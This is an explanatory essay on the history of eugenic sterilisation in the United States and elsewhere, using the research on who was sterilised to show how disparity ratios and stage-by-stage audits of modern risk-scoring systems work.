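# Eugenic sterilisation of the "unfit" as a precedent for auditing automated systems that flag people as high risk

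## What were the eugenic sterilisation programmes, and what is an audit of a risk-scoring system?

Eugenics was a movement, strongest in the first half of the twentieth century, whose supporters held that a society could improve its population by controlling who had children. Eugenicists ran contests for healthy babies and urged families they approved of to have more children. More harshly, they sought to stop people they called "unfit" from having any, usually through a vasectomy for men or an operation on the fallopian tubes for women. *Eugenics, sterilization, and historical memory in the United States* (Stern, 2016) traces this harsher part of the movement through California's records. Eugenicists applied the word "unfit" to people with mental illness or intellectual disability, and also to many whose main trouble was poverty or a juvenile court record.

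Public agencies today also single people out based on predictions, often made by a computer. A program gives each person, household or place a risk score, and staff focus on those with high scores. Researchers and regulators have developed ways to check whether such systems treat some groups more harshly than others. Sterilisation officials acted on the prediction that certain people would have defective children or fail to look after them. Historians now know a fair amount about whom those officials chose, so one can ask which modern checks would have revealed the pattern in their choices at the time.

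### The American laws

Indiana passed the world's first sterilisation law in 1907. By 1937, when Georgia passed the last American one, 32 states had done so. The laws mostly gave power to the doctors who ran state mental hospitals and state homes for the "feeble-minded", then a diagnosis for people whom doctors judged to have low intelligence. Stern puts the recorded operations at over 60,000. They became more frequent after 1927, when the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*, and peaked at just over 3,900 in 1932.

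A state-by-state tally in *States of Eugenics* (Wellerstein, 2011) comes to 63,643 sterilisations by 1964. Wellerstein warns that such figures are "misleadingly precise", since hospitals surely left many operations unreported, but thinks the order of magnitude is about right. California had 20,108, nearly as many as the next four states together, followed by Virginia with 7,162 and North Carolina with 6,297. Idaho and Arizona had the fewest, with 38 and 30. The existence of a sterilisation law is therefore a poor guide to how many people a state's officials sterilised.

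California passed its first sterilisation law in 1909, and by early 1921 its hospitals had performed almost 80% of all sterilisations reported in the country. Operations fell sharply after 1949 and were close to zero after 1951, but the legislature did not repeal the law until 1979. California also has the best evidence of any state. In 2007 Stern came across 19 reels of microfilm holding thousands of sterilisation documents from the state's institutions, and a research team built a database of about 19,000 recommendations for sterilisation dating from 1919 to 1952.

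Redress in the United States has come late and state by state. Several governors have apologised since the early 2000s. North Carolina set up a compensation programme in 2013, Virginia in 2015 and California in 2021. California stopped taking applications at the end of 2023.

### Other countries, and what survivors have received

Alberta, Canada, sterilised about 2,800 people under a law that lasted from 1928 to 1972. One survivor, Leilani Muir, won damages in court in 1996, and the province settled with hundreds of others over the next few years. Sweden recorded about 63,000 sterilisations between 1935 and 1975, and historians still disagree about how many involved coercion. From 1999, the state paid 175,000 kronor each to survivors who could show that they had not freely agreed. Germany passed its law in July 1933, and it took effect in January 1934. Herrmann and Braun (2010), in *Das Gesetz,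 das nicht aufhebbar ist*, count at least 360,000 people sterilised under it by 1945, while the Bundestag's *Aufarbeitung von NS-„Euthanasie“ und Zwangssterilisationen* (2024) gives about 400,000. Survivors there have been able to claim hardship payments since 1980, and parliament recognised them as victims of Nazi persecution in January 2025. Japan's law ran from 1948 to 1996, and doctors performed 24,993 operations under it, including some with the patient's consent, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's *旧優生保護法補償金等支給法への対応状況について*. Japan began paying compensation in 2025 and is still taking claims.

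Compensation in Germany was delayed partly because the sterilisation law had defined its targets by diagnosis. West Germany's compensation act of 1956 covered people whom the Nazis had persecuted for political opposition, race, faith or worldview, which excluded those sterilised because of a diagnosis. Herrmann and Braun quote a state secretary in the finance ministry who argued in 1957 that the sterilisation law was not typically Nazi, since Sweden, Denmark, Finland and some American states had similar ones. In the same year, a compensation office in Tübingen rejected a woman's claim without re-examining her original classification, because a doctor had "objectively" established that she had a hereditary disease.

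Survivors could claim a single payment of 5,000 marks from 1980 and a monthly supplement from 1988, but both counted as hardship relief rather than compensation for a wrong. In 2007 the Bundestag formally condemned the 1933 law without declaring it void. Grundl reports in *Den Opfern ihre Geschichte zurückgeben* that the Bundestag went further in a unanimous vote in January 2025. Grundl, a member of parliament who helped to initiate the motion, describes plans to secure patient files and hold a national conference, but mentions no new payments.

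The turning point in Japan came on 3 July 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that the sterilisation provisions had violated the constitution and that the state owed damages. That October, parliament passed a compensation law that provides 15 million yen for a sterilised person and 5 million for a spouse. Claims close on 16 January 2030. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *旧優生保護法の補償審査、第20回部会で49件中23件を認定*, reports the government's latest figures, which show 2,847 claims of all kinds and 2,061 approvals by the end of September 2026. Sterilised people account for 933 of the approvals for full compensation, and 694 of them are women. The 933 approvals equal a little under 4% of the 24,993 operations. The government did not calculate this percentage, and it is rough because many of the people concerned have died and the law also covers operations that doctors performed outside the old statute.

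New claims are now scarce, with only 42 in September. 那谷 (2026) reported in *強制不妊救済へ発信強化* that Hyogo Prefecture, which ran its own eugenic campaign in the 1960s and 1970s, planned to start sending leaflets in November to all 450,000 households in 12 municipalities. Hospital records of the operations often no longer exist, so the review panel accepts testimony that is plausible and not clearly unreasonable.

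### How a risk-scoring system works

A city housing office might want to know which of its tenants will fall badly behind with the rent. It could start with ten years of tenancy files showing each tenant's age, income, household size, district and payment history. Each file also shows whether the tenant received an eviction notice within the following year. This recorded outcome, called the label, is what the system is built to predict. A computer program searches the files for combinations of details that tended to go with an eviction notice and turns them into a formula, which engineers call a model.

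The office then runs the model on its current tenants. One of them gets a risk score of 83 out of 100. The managers have set a threshold of 80, so the system flags the case for action. A caseworker opens the file and decides what action to take, such as a phone call, a repayment plan or a court summons.

People make choices throughout this chain, and a choice that looks technical can determine who gets flagged. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that wants a program to identify good employees. Someone has to define "good". If the company chooses punctuality, and staff from immigrant families tend to live further away and depend on unreliable buses, the program will score them lower however well they work.

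Labels can also carry over the judgments of earlier officials. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications using rules derived from its own past admissions. The program added no new bias, but it turned the staff's existing discrimination against women and people with an immigrant background into a procedure.

A proxy is a recorded fact used in place of something that was not measured. The eviction notice in the housing example is a proxy for serious arrears, but an imperfect one, because some landlords' agents send notices sooner than others. Arrests are a common proxy for crime. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will make more arrests there, and a model that uses arrests as its label will score that neighbourhood as more dangerous than it is. A proxy can also stand in for a person's group. A file that omits ethnic origin may still record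 district, which gives much the same information where people of different origins live apart.

Researchers who study discrimination also use proxies. California's sterilisation forms had no consistent category for people of Mexican origin, so Novak and Lira's team identified them by Spanish surname, as the two explain in Smithsonian magazine's *California Once Targeted Latinas for Forced Sterilization*. In 1950, 88% of Californians with a Spanish surname were of Mexican descent.

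Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts that caseworkers can be relied on to catch mistakes, as they are supposed to. They may lack the time or knowledge to question a computer's recommendation, and following it also spares them some of the blame if things go wrong. An audit therefore has to examine what caseworkers do with the flags as well as the model itself.

### What an audit measures

An audit is a systematic check of how a selection system works and whom it affects. The operator or outsiders may carry it out. Audits can cover many things, such as the quality of the records and the accuracy of the predictions, but nearly all involve some counting by group, and the basic calculations are short.

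Suppose the housing office has 1,000 tenants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and that over a year the system flags 30 people in A and 48 in B. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags, or that officials act on, in a given period. The disparity ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's:

- selection rate of A = 30 / 1,000 = 3%
- selection rate of B = 48 / 1,000 = 4.8%
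- disparity ratio of B to A = 4.8 / 3 = 1.6

A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Here a tenant in group B is 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a tenant in group A.

The ratio of 1.6 is uncertain because the counts are small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.02 to 2.5, so the true gap could be negligible or much larger. The result also depends on which rates the auditor divides. The shares of tenants the system did not flag are 95.2% and 97%, and their ratio is 0.98, which looks almost perfectly equal although the data are the same. Even a large, certain ratio would not show the cause. More tenants in group B may be having trouble with the rent, or the office may have been quicker to send them notices.

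The disparity ratio also depends on the comparison population, meaning the people counted in the denominator. So far these have been the office's own tenants. Suppose that group A has 50,000 residents in the city and group B has 20,000. Measured against all residents, the selection rates become 0.06% and 0.24%, and the disparity ratio rises from 1.6 to 4. Both ratios are correct, but the first covers only what happens to people once they are tenants, while the second also reflects whatever made people in group B more likely to be tenants. Sterilisation rates can likewise be measured against the patients of an institution or against everybody in the state. Novak and Lira measured against patients, and even within the institutions they found a sterilisation rate 59% higher for Latinas than for other women.

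California's 1909 law allowed the sterilisation of any inmate if the officials in charge believed it would benefit the inmate's "physical, mental or moral condition". Amendments in 1913 and 1917 added hereditary insanity, "feeble-mindedness" and other diagnoses as grounds. They did not name any ethnic group, so nobody could have learned from the statute whether one was sterilised more often than others.

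The German law likewise listed conditions, among them schizophrenia, hereditary deafness, congenital "feeble-mindedness" and alcoholism. According to Herrmann and Braun, its makers considered adding racial grounds but dropped the idea for reasons of foreign policy. In 1937 the regime secretly sterilised the children of German women and Black soldiers of the Rhineland occupation, in breach of its own law. On paper, then, these programmes selected people by medical condition, but the listed criteria alone would not show whom they actually reached.

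## How did a person come to be classed as "unfit"?

The process that led to sterilisation usually began when someone with no medical training, such as a parent, husband, police officer or probation officer, complained about a person's behaviour. A court or commission then sent that person to a state institution, where staff gave a mental test and made a diagnosis. The superintendent, who was the doctor in charge, recommended an operation, one or more officials approved it, and a surgeon performed it, often shortly before the patient went home. Everyone who handled the case after the complaint worked from a file that already contained it.

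### Complaint, commitment and test

*Racialization and Reproduction* (Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues, 2023) describes the main routes into California's institutions. Relatives committed some people. Juvenile officials sent others, usually through a court, and reform schools transferred young people they no longer wanted to keep. A few people committed themselves. People who entered by any of these routes could leave only when the authorities agreed.

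A Virginia case shows how loosely people could be committed to institutions. Lombardo (1985) reconstructed it from court records in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*. In the autumn of 1916, two Richmond policemen came to Willie Mallory's home while her husband George was away working at a sawmill. They arrested her, two male visitors and eight of her children. A juvenile court took the younger children away without telling their father. A commission declared Mallory and two of her daughters "feeble-minded", and all three went to the Virginia Colony, a state institution for people with epilepsy or that diagnosis.

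Mallory later described the examination under oath. A doctor asked whether she could tell if there was salt in bread, whether she knew how to tie her shoes, and whether a picture on the wall showed a dog or a lady. By her account, he then said "I can't get that woman in", and a probation officer told him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves". Virginia's law required two months of observation and an intelligence test. Her testimony is one side's version, but a court later freed her daughter Nannie, whom the same commission had examined, because officials had not followed the procedure. By then the Colony's superintendent, Albert Priddy, had sterilised Mallory and her daughter Jessie and discharged them. When George Mallory wrote to demand Nannie's return, Priddy threatened to have him arrested and brought to the Colony too.

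Virginia's law required the Binet-Simon scale, a series of tasks graded by the age at which a typical child can manage them. The result is a mental age. Dividing it by the person's actual age and multiplying by 100 gives an intelligence quotient, or IQ, so 100 is normal. Kaniecki and colleagues put the "feeble-minded" range at roughly 20 to 80. Within that range, doctors called people with an IQ above about 50 "morons", those between about 25 and 50 "imbeciles", and those below that "idiots", though the limits varied somewhat between textbooks.

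The difference between "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" had practical consequences. A superintendent might send "morons" home or out to work, so they were the patients he worried might have children. The first eight women whom Priddy proposed for sterilisation, in June 1916, were in his board's words "of such high mental grades as might warrant their release". Priddy gave priority to women who could hold a job outside. California's superintendents reasoned in much the same way. The head of Norwalk State Hospital thought that "every person of the proper age" should have the operation before leaving, and at the Sonoma State Home most patients had it before parole. On this logic, a young woman who could cook and clean was a more urgent case than someone with a severe disability who was never going to leave.

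### Poverty and conduct as evidence of defect

A test score was only part of a diagnosis. Doctors also called people "feeble-minded" because they seemed unable to do productive work or behave as others expected, so almost any kind of trouble could count as a symptom. At Sonoma, staff justified sterilising women by pointing to sexual promiscuity or a failure to keep to domestic norms. Men more often arrived there after committing crimes, and staff tended to describe the men's sterilisations as treatment.

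Priddy wrote in his annual reports that prostitutes never reform "because they are defectives". But he also treated their way of life as evidence that they were defective, so only respectable behaviour could have counted against the diagnosis. Officials could hold conduct against a girl even if she had not chosen it. In North Carolina, Elaine Riddick became pregnant by rape at 13. A welfare worker considered her "feeble-minded" and promiscuous, the broadcaster WRAL reports, and a doctor sterilised her on the state's orders when she gave birth at 14.

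Immigrant origin also counted against people. Eugenicists believed immigrants were more prone to "feeble-mindedness" and mental illness, and California officials often blamed foreigners for the state's supposedly high rate of insanity. The Department of Institutions had its own deportation office. Doctors portrayed patients of Mexican origin as mentally defective and likely to have too many children, according to *Mexican Americans and Eugenic Sterilization*, an article based on the state's sterilisation papers. Some of those patients and their families fought the operations.

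The reasons on file are not always the real ones. George Mallory's lawyer sued Priddy for damages on behalf of Mallory's wife, and Priddy won by arguing that the operation had been medically necessary. The judge still warned him to stop until the law changed. Priddy kept recommending sterilisations, but now always gave "pelvic disease" as the ground. Wellerstein notes that doctors at Stockton State Hospital in California agreed on a diagnosis in at least one case because it would make the request easier. Counts of the diagnoses in such files therefore partly reflect what doctors thought would be approved.

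### "Whenever in the opinion"

California's 1909 statute was a single paragraph that opened with the words "Whenever in the opinion of the medical superintendent". A doctor's opinion was therefore enough to start a case. He did not have to establish any fact about the patient, such as a test score or a family history of illness. Nor did he have to consider every patient or explain why he had chosen one over another. The superintendent then consulted two state officials, and the operation could go ahead if any two of the three thought it would benefit the patient, so he needed to persuade only one of the officials.

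The 1913 law that added hereditary insanity as a ground also allowed the central hospital department to order sterilisations itself, but it repeated the 1909 paragraph word for word. In practice the department waited for superintendents to send it names. Frederick Hatch, the official who had drafted the original law, could veto any request until his death in 1924. He approved every request that survives in print, whether or not it mentioned heredity. By the 1940s, superintendents were ticking boxes on a standard form for mental disease, "feeble-mindedness", "perversion" and syphilis, and the department could approve a request on the day it arrived. Patients had no right of appeal until 1951.

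Superintendents usually asked relatives for consent, although the law did not require it. Wellerstein regards this mainly as protection against lawsuits. Some hospitals made a patient's release depend on the relatives' consent, which left families little choice.

Harry Laughlin, of the Eugenics Record Office in New York state, wanted far more sterilisation and was one of the sharpest critics of California's statute. In 1922 he published a survey of American sterilisation laws. He thought a good law should make every step mandatory: somebody must appoint the officials, and the officials must examine the people concerned, determine the facts of each case and then order the operation. If the law said "may" at any step, the whole procedure became optional for the doctors. Laughlin found seven uses of "may" in California's statute, printed them in bold type and called the law "ineffective", since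 a superintendent could ignore it.

California nonetheless sterilised far more people than any other state, and Wellerstein thinks this was because its law was loosely worded. Doctors elsewhere told Laughlin that complicated procedures and fear of being sued kept them from operating. A California superintendent keen to sterilise met hardly any obstacles.

Laughlin's proposed law, which Wellerstein reproduces in *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, covered the whole population, inside and outside institutions. A "State Eugenicist" would investigate people on his own initiative or after a complaint from an official, an organisation or any citizen. He would then take the case to court, where the person could have a lawyer at public expense and ask for a jury of six. Laughlin's ten "socially inadequate classes" included the "feeble-minded", the insane, blind and deaf people,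 and "dependent" people, among whom he counted orphans, the homeless and paupers. To order the sterilisation of someone in one of these classes, the court also had to find that at least a quarter of the person's possible children would probably be socially inadequate, or that half would carry the genes for social inadequacy.

No American state went that far, though Virginia borrowed some of Laughlin's language in 1924. Germany came closer by requiring doctors, even those outside state institutions, to report candidates to special sterilisation courts or risk a fine. Wellerstein thinks this reporting duty accounts for much of the difference between the German and American sterilisation totals.

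### One law, very different hospitals

California hospitals with similar patients sterilised them at different rates, which suggests that their superintendents were not applying a common medical standard. Sonoma (5,530), Patton (4,585) and Stockton (2,669) performed 68% of the 18,792 operations that the state recorded up to 1950. Camarillo performed only 58, or 0.3%, although it had more patients than any other institution by the 1940s.

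Agnews and Stockton make a fairer comparison than one involving Camarillo or Sonoma. Camarillo opened about three decades after the first sterilisation law, and Sonoma housed people with intellectual disabilities, while most of the other institutions were for the mentally ill. Agnews and Stockton were both large hospitals for the mentally ill and were open throughout the period. Agnews performed 799 operations, less than a third of Stockton's number.

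Wellerstein attributes the gap to the men who ran the hospitals. Fred Clark, who ran Stockton from 1906 to 1929, believed that a vasectomy could improve a man's mental health. He was following the Austrian physiologist Eugen Steinach, who held that the operation increased hormone production and gave the patient new energy. Most doctors and most eugenicists doubted this. For women, Clark argued that sterilisation would prevent another breakdown after childbirth. Leonard Stocking, who ran Agnews from 1903 to 1931, thought heredity mattered little in mental illness and seldom ordered the operation. He favoured other treatments, including electrical stimulation, ultraviolet light and hypnosis, but was no champion of patients' rights.

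Fred Butler at Sonoma was the most committed eugenicist of the three, but even he did not require a patient's condition to be hereditary. He said in 1930 that his staff "practically disregard" the question, since a "feeble-minded" mother could rarely look after children properly. He also wanted to free beds and save the counties money. Two patients with the same condition could therefore have had very different chances of being sterilised depending on which hospital admitted them, and a patient at Sonoma might have the operation for reasons unrelated to heredity.

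Wellerstein admits that his evidence comes mostly from what superintendents published, and that the three men may not be typical. Events after Butler retired in 1949 do fit Wellerstein's account. Sonoma by then accounted for 53% of the state's annual operations, and between 1951 and 1952 the statewide number fell by 80%. But in those same years a new director of the department was taking power from the superintendents and demanding better evidence of need and consent, so Butler's departure cannot explain the whole fall.

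### North Carolina's welfare officials

In most states, officials could propose sterilisation only for people in institutions. North Carolina's law, which the North Carolina Court of Appeals quotes in *In re House* (2016), also covered people living at home. The county superintendent of public welfare, who ran poor relief, acted as "prosecutor" for any resident outside an institution. He had to start a case when "in his opinion" the operation would improve the person mentally, morally or physically, when he thought it was for the public good, or when he thought the person was likely to have children with a serious disease or deficiency. He also had to start one if the next of kin or a guardian asked in writing.

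The arrangement let an official propose sterilisation for the same families whose relief payments he controlled. A mother who depended on a caseworker for money could not easily argue with him, and each of his visits could add to her file. WFAE (2012) reported that Janice Black was 14 when social workers labelled her "feeble-minded" and recommended the operation.

North Carolina had more checks than California. A physician who knew the case had to confirm the person's condition under oath, and the welfare superintendent had to put the petition to a state Eugenics Board, which held a hearing. At least three members had to sign an order, according to the University of Vermont. But the board was hardly neutral. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)* lists its five members as the attorney general, the secretary of the board of health, the heads of two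 state hospitals, and the state's Commissioner of Public Welfare. The two hospital heads ran the kind of institution that sent petitions, and the commissioner worked in the same field as the county officials who sent the other petitions.

Some welfare workers bypassed the board. The woman in *In re House* was 22 and pregnant when a county social worker took her to a hospital in November 1974. She testified that the social worker beat her against a wall and threatened to take away her two daughters unless she had an abortion and a sterilisation. The state commission that heard her claim accepted that the operation was involuntary. Nobody could find a petition, a notice, a hearing or an order, and the judges remarked that many other sterilisations had taken place outside the law. Such operations would not appear in the board's files, which are the best record of North Carolina's programme.

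### Carrie Buck

The best-documented case is that of Carrie Buck, whose sterilisation order the US Supreme Court upheld in 1927, along with the practice of compulsory sterilisation. Buck grew up in Charlottesville, Virginia, with foster parents named Dobbs. In January 1924, when she was 17 and seven months pregnant, they asked a local commission to declare her "feeble-minded" and send her away. Their evidence was inconsistent. In one document they said her symptoms had appeared at ten or eleven, but at the hearing they said they had noticed them since her birth, although she had come to them at three or four. They said they could not afford to keep her, but later told Priddy that they would happily take her back once she was sterilised.

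Buck gave birth to a daughter, Vivian, in March, and arrived at the Virginia Colony in June. Buck's mother, Emma, was already an inmate there. Virginia had just passed a sterilisation law, and Priddy, mindful of the Mallory lawsuit, wanted the courts to approve it before anyone operated. His board chose Buck for the test case. Priddy testified that she had a mental age of nine, which made her a "middle-grade moron". Lombardo reports only the mental age, but the American version of the test counted adults as 16 years old, so a mental age of nine gives an IQ of about 56.

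The county court heard the case in November 1924. The Colony's lawyer, Aubrey Strode, who had written the sterilisation law, had to show both that Buck was "feeble-minded" and that the defect ran in her family. He called eight local witnesses, many of whom had never met Buck and talked about her relatives instead. One who had known her at school recalled that she wrote notes to boys. Laughlin, who had not examined her, sent a written statement based on information from Priddy, including the opinion that the Bucks belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South". As for the third generation, a social worker testified that Buck's daughter Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite normal".

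Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He could have produced her school records, which show that she reached the sixth grade after five years. One of her last teachers had written "very good" for both conduct and lessons. He could also have asked who the baby's father was. Buck said late in life that a nephew of Mrs Dobbs had raped her while Mrs Dobbs was away, which would explain why the family was so eager to be rid of her. This account rests on what she told Lombardo in 1982 and on a 1980 newspaper article, but any lawyer at the time could have found the contradictions in the Dobbses' statements.

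Lombardo argues that Whitehead meant to lose, and the evidence is strong. Whitehead was a childhood friend of Strode's and had sat on the Colony's board, where he regularly moved to approve the sterilisations that Priddy proposed. The Colony had named a building after him. His brief for Virginia's highest court ran to barely eight pages, against Strode's forty-four. After that court ruled against Buck, Whitehead and Strode appeared together before the Colony's board and, according to the minutes, advised that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the US Supreme Court. A lawyer does not normally tell his client's opponents that her appeal is going well for them, so this meeting is stronger evidence than the friendship and the short brief, which might have indicated only a lazy lawyer.

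In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described Virginia's procedure, which included a petition, notice to the patient and her guardian, a hearing before the Colony's board, and two levels of appeal. He had "no doubt" that it protected her rights. He took the findings about Buck and her family as given because the lower court had made them and nobody had contested them. He wrote that since the state could ask its best citizens to die for it, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He also argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination justified compulsory sterilisation.

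Whitehead had also objected that the law applied only to people in institutions. Holmes called this "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments" and answered that a state may begin with the people within its reach. He wrote of the Bucks that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The label was wrong even by the standards of the time, since Priddy had classed both Carrie and Emma Buck as "morons", a category above "imbecile".

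Every safeguard that Holmes described existed on paper. Buck had a guardian, Robert Shelton, but the law had the superintendent ask the county court to appoint one, and it gave Shelton a fee for each patient. He later represented as many as 25 patients at a single session. The appeal courts reviewed a record with almost nothing in Buck's favour, because the one person whose job was to present evidence for her had not done so.

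John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent, sterilised Buck on 19 October 1927. Vivian went to school for two years, made the honour roll once, and died of an infectious disease at eight. The Colony sent Buck out to work as a domestic servant. She had to return every year for an examination, and a complaint about her behaviour could have brought her back permanently. She married twice, sang in a church choir and read a lot. When Lombardo met her in December 1982, a few weeks before her death at 76, she could still talk clearly about her childhood.

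## Who was sterilised, and at which stage did the disparity arise?

In most places, the widest gap was between people in state institutions and everyone else, because the laws seldom reached anyone outside. Officials also treated people differently by sex, age, birthplace and ethnic origin, both when committing them to institutions and when choosing whom to sterilise there. Researchers have measured these differences in Utah, California, North Carolina and Alberta, but only Alberta's records let them follow cases from a hospital's proposal to the operation. The official board that decided cases in Alberta added almost nothing to the disparity. Most of it arose earlier, when staff chose which patients to put forward, and some arose later, because only some patients had to agree before they could be sterilised.

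### A programme with almost no victims from minorities

Utah's 1925 sterilisation law applied only to inmates of certain state institutions. From the 1930s the most important of these was a training school for people whom doctors had called "feeble-minded". *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak et al., 2023) identifies 830 people sterilised under the law between 1925 and 1974, 766 of them from the training school. Staff at the school's successor searched the school's old charts, and the researchers added earlier cases from a 1932 master's thesis. They excluded 96 records, mostly because nothing confirmed that the operation had taken place.

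Utah's files list 665 people (80%) as white and not Hispanic, 15 under any other description, and 150 with no race given. Eugenicists praised Utah in 1947 for sterilising a larger proportion of its residents than any other state.

Tabery and colleagues have no racial breakdown of the institutions' residents, so they cannot tell whether 15 was more or less than expected. But a check for racial disparity would have missed most of what was happening in Utah, because a diagnosis and a place in an institution exposed a person to sterilisation there, and the selection rate under the law was zero for everyone else in the state.

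Many of the victims were also young. Of the 381 people whose approximate age is known, 249 were under 20, though this sample skews young because the school withheld birth years before 1929. Slightly more than half of the 830 were female. In 1928 a teenage girl told a local religious leader that a relative had repeatedly raped her, but he did not believe her. She went to the state hospital, where doctors diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her. The religious leader later admitted that another relative had probably been selling her for sex.

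### Ethnic origin inside California's institutions

California's institutions held a more varied population, which allowed Novak, Lira and colleagues (2018), in *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program, 1920–1945*, to compare ethnic groups among the patients. They started with 17,852 forms on which institutions recommended patients for sterilisation, and removed 490 that lacked the patient's age, sex or institution. They classed the remaining 17,362 patients as Latino or not by matching their surnames to a list of Spanish surnames from the 1980 census.

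They also needed to know how many people in each group had been at risk. The censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940 recorded the residents of every state institution, 11,110 people in 1920 and 27,257 in 1940. The researchers assumed that numbers changed at a steady pace between censuses, and they used the 1940 figures through 1945. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events, separately for women and men. It estimated how many times higher the sterilisation rate was in one group than in another, adjusted for age and period.

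Latina women had 1.59 times the sterilisation rate of other women (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 1.70), and Latino men had 1.23 times the rate of other men (1.15 to 1.31). The model also included a separate baseline rate for each institution, which mattered because Stockton and Agnews differed so much. Without this, Latinas might have appeared to be at higher risk merely because more of them lived in hospitals whose superintendents were keen on sterilisation.

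The forms record recommendations, and nobody can confirm which patients had the operation. Surnames are also an imperfect guide to ethnicity, especially for women. A Mexican American woman who married a man called Miller would be counted as non-Latina, and a non-Latina woman who married a man called Garcia as Latina. Such random errors make two groups look more alike than they are, so they probably shrank the ratio for women.

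The denominator is a less obvious weakness, because a census counts only the people in a hospital on one day. If Latina patients had shorter stays than others, more of them would have passed through each bed in a year. Since many patients were sterilised just before they left, the Latina rate per resident would then be higher even if doctors sterilised the same share of every group's admissions. The census does not record how long people stayed, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened.

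Differences by sex were smaller than those by ethnic origin. Stern (2021) reports that women and girls were 14% more likely than men and boys to be sterilised between 1919 and 1952. But Novak and colleagues found higher rates among men until about 1926 and among women afterwards, so the result of an audit comparing the sexes would have depended on whether it was done in 1923 or 1935.

### The same immigrants, measured against the whole state

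Novak and colleagues' comparison population was the patients, so their ratios leave out the question of who became a patient. Commitment and sterilisation fit together in a simple way:

- sterilised people / state residents = (institution residents / state residents) × (sterilised people / institution residents)

A stage-by-stage audit measures the disparity between groups at each step, from referral to final action. The disparity at each step is one group's rate divided by another's, and these ratios multiply to give the overall disparity.

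Kaniecki and colleagues measured both institutionalisation and sterilisation in California by birthplace, combining four censuses from 1910 to 1940 with 13,499 sterilisation forms that recorded the patient's birthplace. About 0.29% of US-born Californians were in state institutions on census day, compared with 0.59% of immigrants born outside Asia. Once inside, however, these immigrants were sterilised at 0.54 times the rate of US-born patients, and this ratio was the same for women and men.

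- disparity ratio for being in an institution = 0.59 / 0.29 = 2.0
- disparity ratio for sterilisation inside = 0.54
- disparity ratio for the whole state = 2.0 × 0.54 = 1.1

Kaniecki and colleagues do not multiply the two ratios. The product is approximate because the first ratio includes a census taken before the period the forms cover, but dividing the number of forms directly by the state's population gives almost the same result, 1.07.

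Three auditors could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same immigrants. One who looked only at hospital patients would have thought that doctors sterilised immigrants less often than others. Another who compared sterilisations with the state's population would have found nearly equal rates, and a third who studied commitments would have found that immigrants were twice as likely to be committed.

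Even the apparent leniency inside the hospitals is doubtful, because the immigrants were older. More than half of those in institutions were 50 or over, against 35% of US-born patients, and doctors seldom sterilised anyone of that age. Kaniecki and colleagues could not adjust for age because their Asian-born group was too small to divide further. A rough check is possible from their published totals, though they did not make one. The table shows the number of sterilisation forms from 1920 to 1945 for every 100 residents counted in the censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940. Figures can exceed 100 because the forms cover 26 years, while the censuses counted residents on only three days.

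| Age | Born abroad, outside Asia | Born in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 121 | 87 |
| 20–29 | 88 | 76 |
| 30–39 | 42 | 38 |
| 40–49 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 50 and over | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All ages | 15 | 29 |

Immigrants had a higher rate than US-born patients in every age group under 50. Their overall rate was about half the US-born rate only because so many of them were past the age at which doctors operated. If immigrants had had forms at the same rates as US-born patients of the same age, about 1,990 would have had one. The actual number was 2,266, so the ratio is 1.14 after adjusting for age, compared with 0.54 before.

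This correction relies on recorded birthplaces, which are missing from nearly a quarter of the forms. If all the patients with no recorded birthplace were born in the United States, the ratio would fall to roughly 0.8. The statewide figure of 1.1 is also not adjusted for age, which would require the ages of all Californians by birthplace. The figures are therefore not enough to determine whether immigrants were treated more leniently inside the hospitals.

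The pattern was different for women born in China, Japan, Korea, India or the Philippines. They were no more likely than US-born women to be in an institution, but once there they were sterilised at twice the rate of US-born women (confidence interval 1.61 to 2.48). Nearly all of this disparity therefore arose after commitment. The estimate is based on only 85 women. The disparity shrank but remained when Kaniecki and colleagues assumed that every patient with no recorded birthplace was US-born.

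Asian-born men were sterilised at about the same rate as US-born men over the whole period, but at 1.31 times the rate before 1933 and 0.73 times afterwards. The researchers picked 1933 after seeing where the lines crossed on a graph, so the split is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance. The early excess disappeared when they counted patients with no recorded birthplace as US-born.

### Race in North Carolina, inferred from counties

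In North Carolina, welfare officials could also propose people living at home for sterilisation. The Eugenics Board reported 2,163 operations between July 1958 and June 1968, of which 1,805 (83%) were on people from outside an institution.

The county figures in the reports do not break down the operations by race, so Price and Darity (2010), in *The Economics of Race and Eugenic Sterilization in North Carolina*, compared the counties' populations. They found that the expected number of operations, both in total and outside institutions, rose with the Black share of a county's residents. No other racial group's share had this effect. The pattern outside institutions remained when a later version of the analysis took account of income, population density and the use of state psychiatric hospitals. However, the hospital figures date from 1980, six years after the programme's last operations,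 which weakens this check.

County figures alone cannot show who was sterilised. A welfare superintendent in a county with many Black residents could have petitioned mostly against white families. The number of operations also varied between counties for reasons that had little to do with population size. Scotland County had 87 operations in those ten years, nearly twice as many as Wake County, which contains the state capital and had several times the population.

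Records of individual patients make the racial explanation much more credible. The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities* gives preliminary results from a research group that is reconstructing individual cases. Between 1950 and 1966, Black women in North Carolina were sterilised at more than three times the rate of white women and more than twelve times the rate of white men. The county study could not have found differences between women and men of the same race because its data did not record sex.

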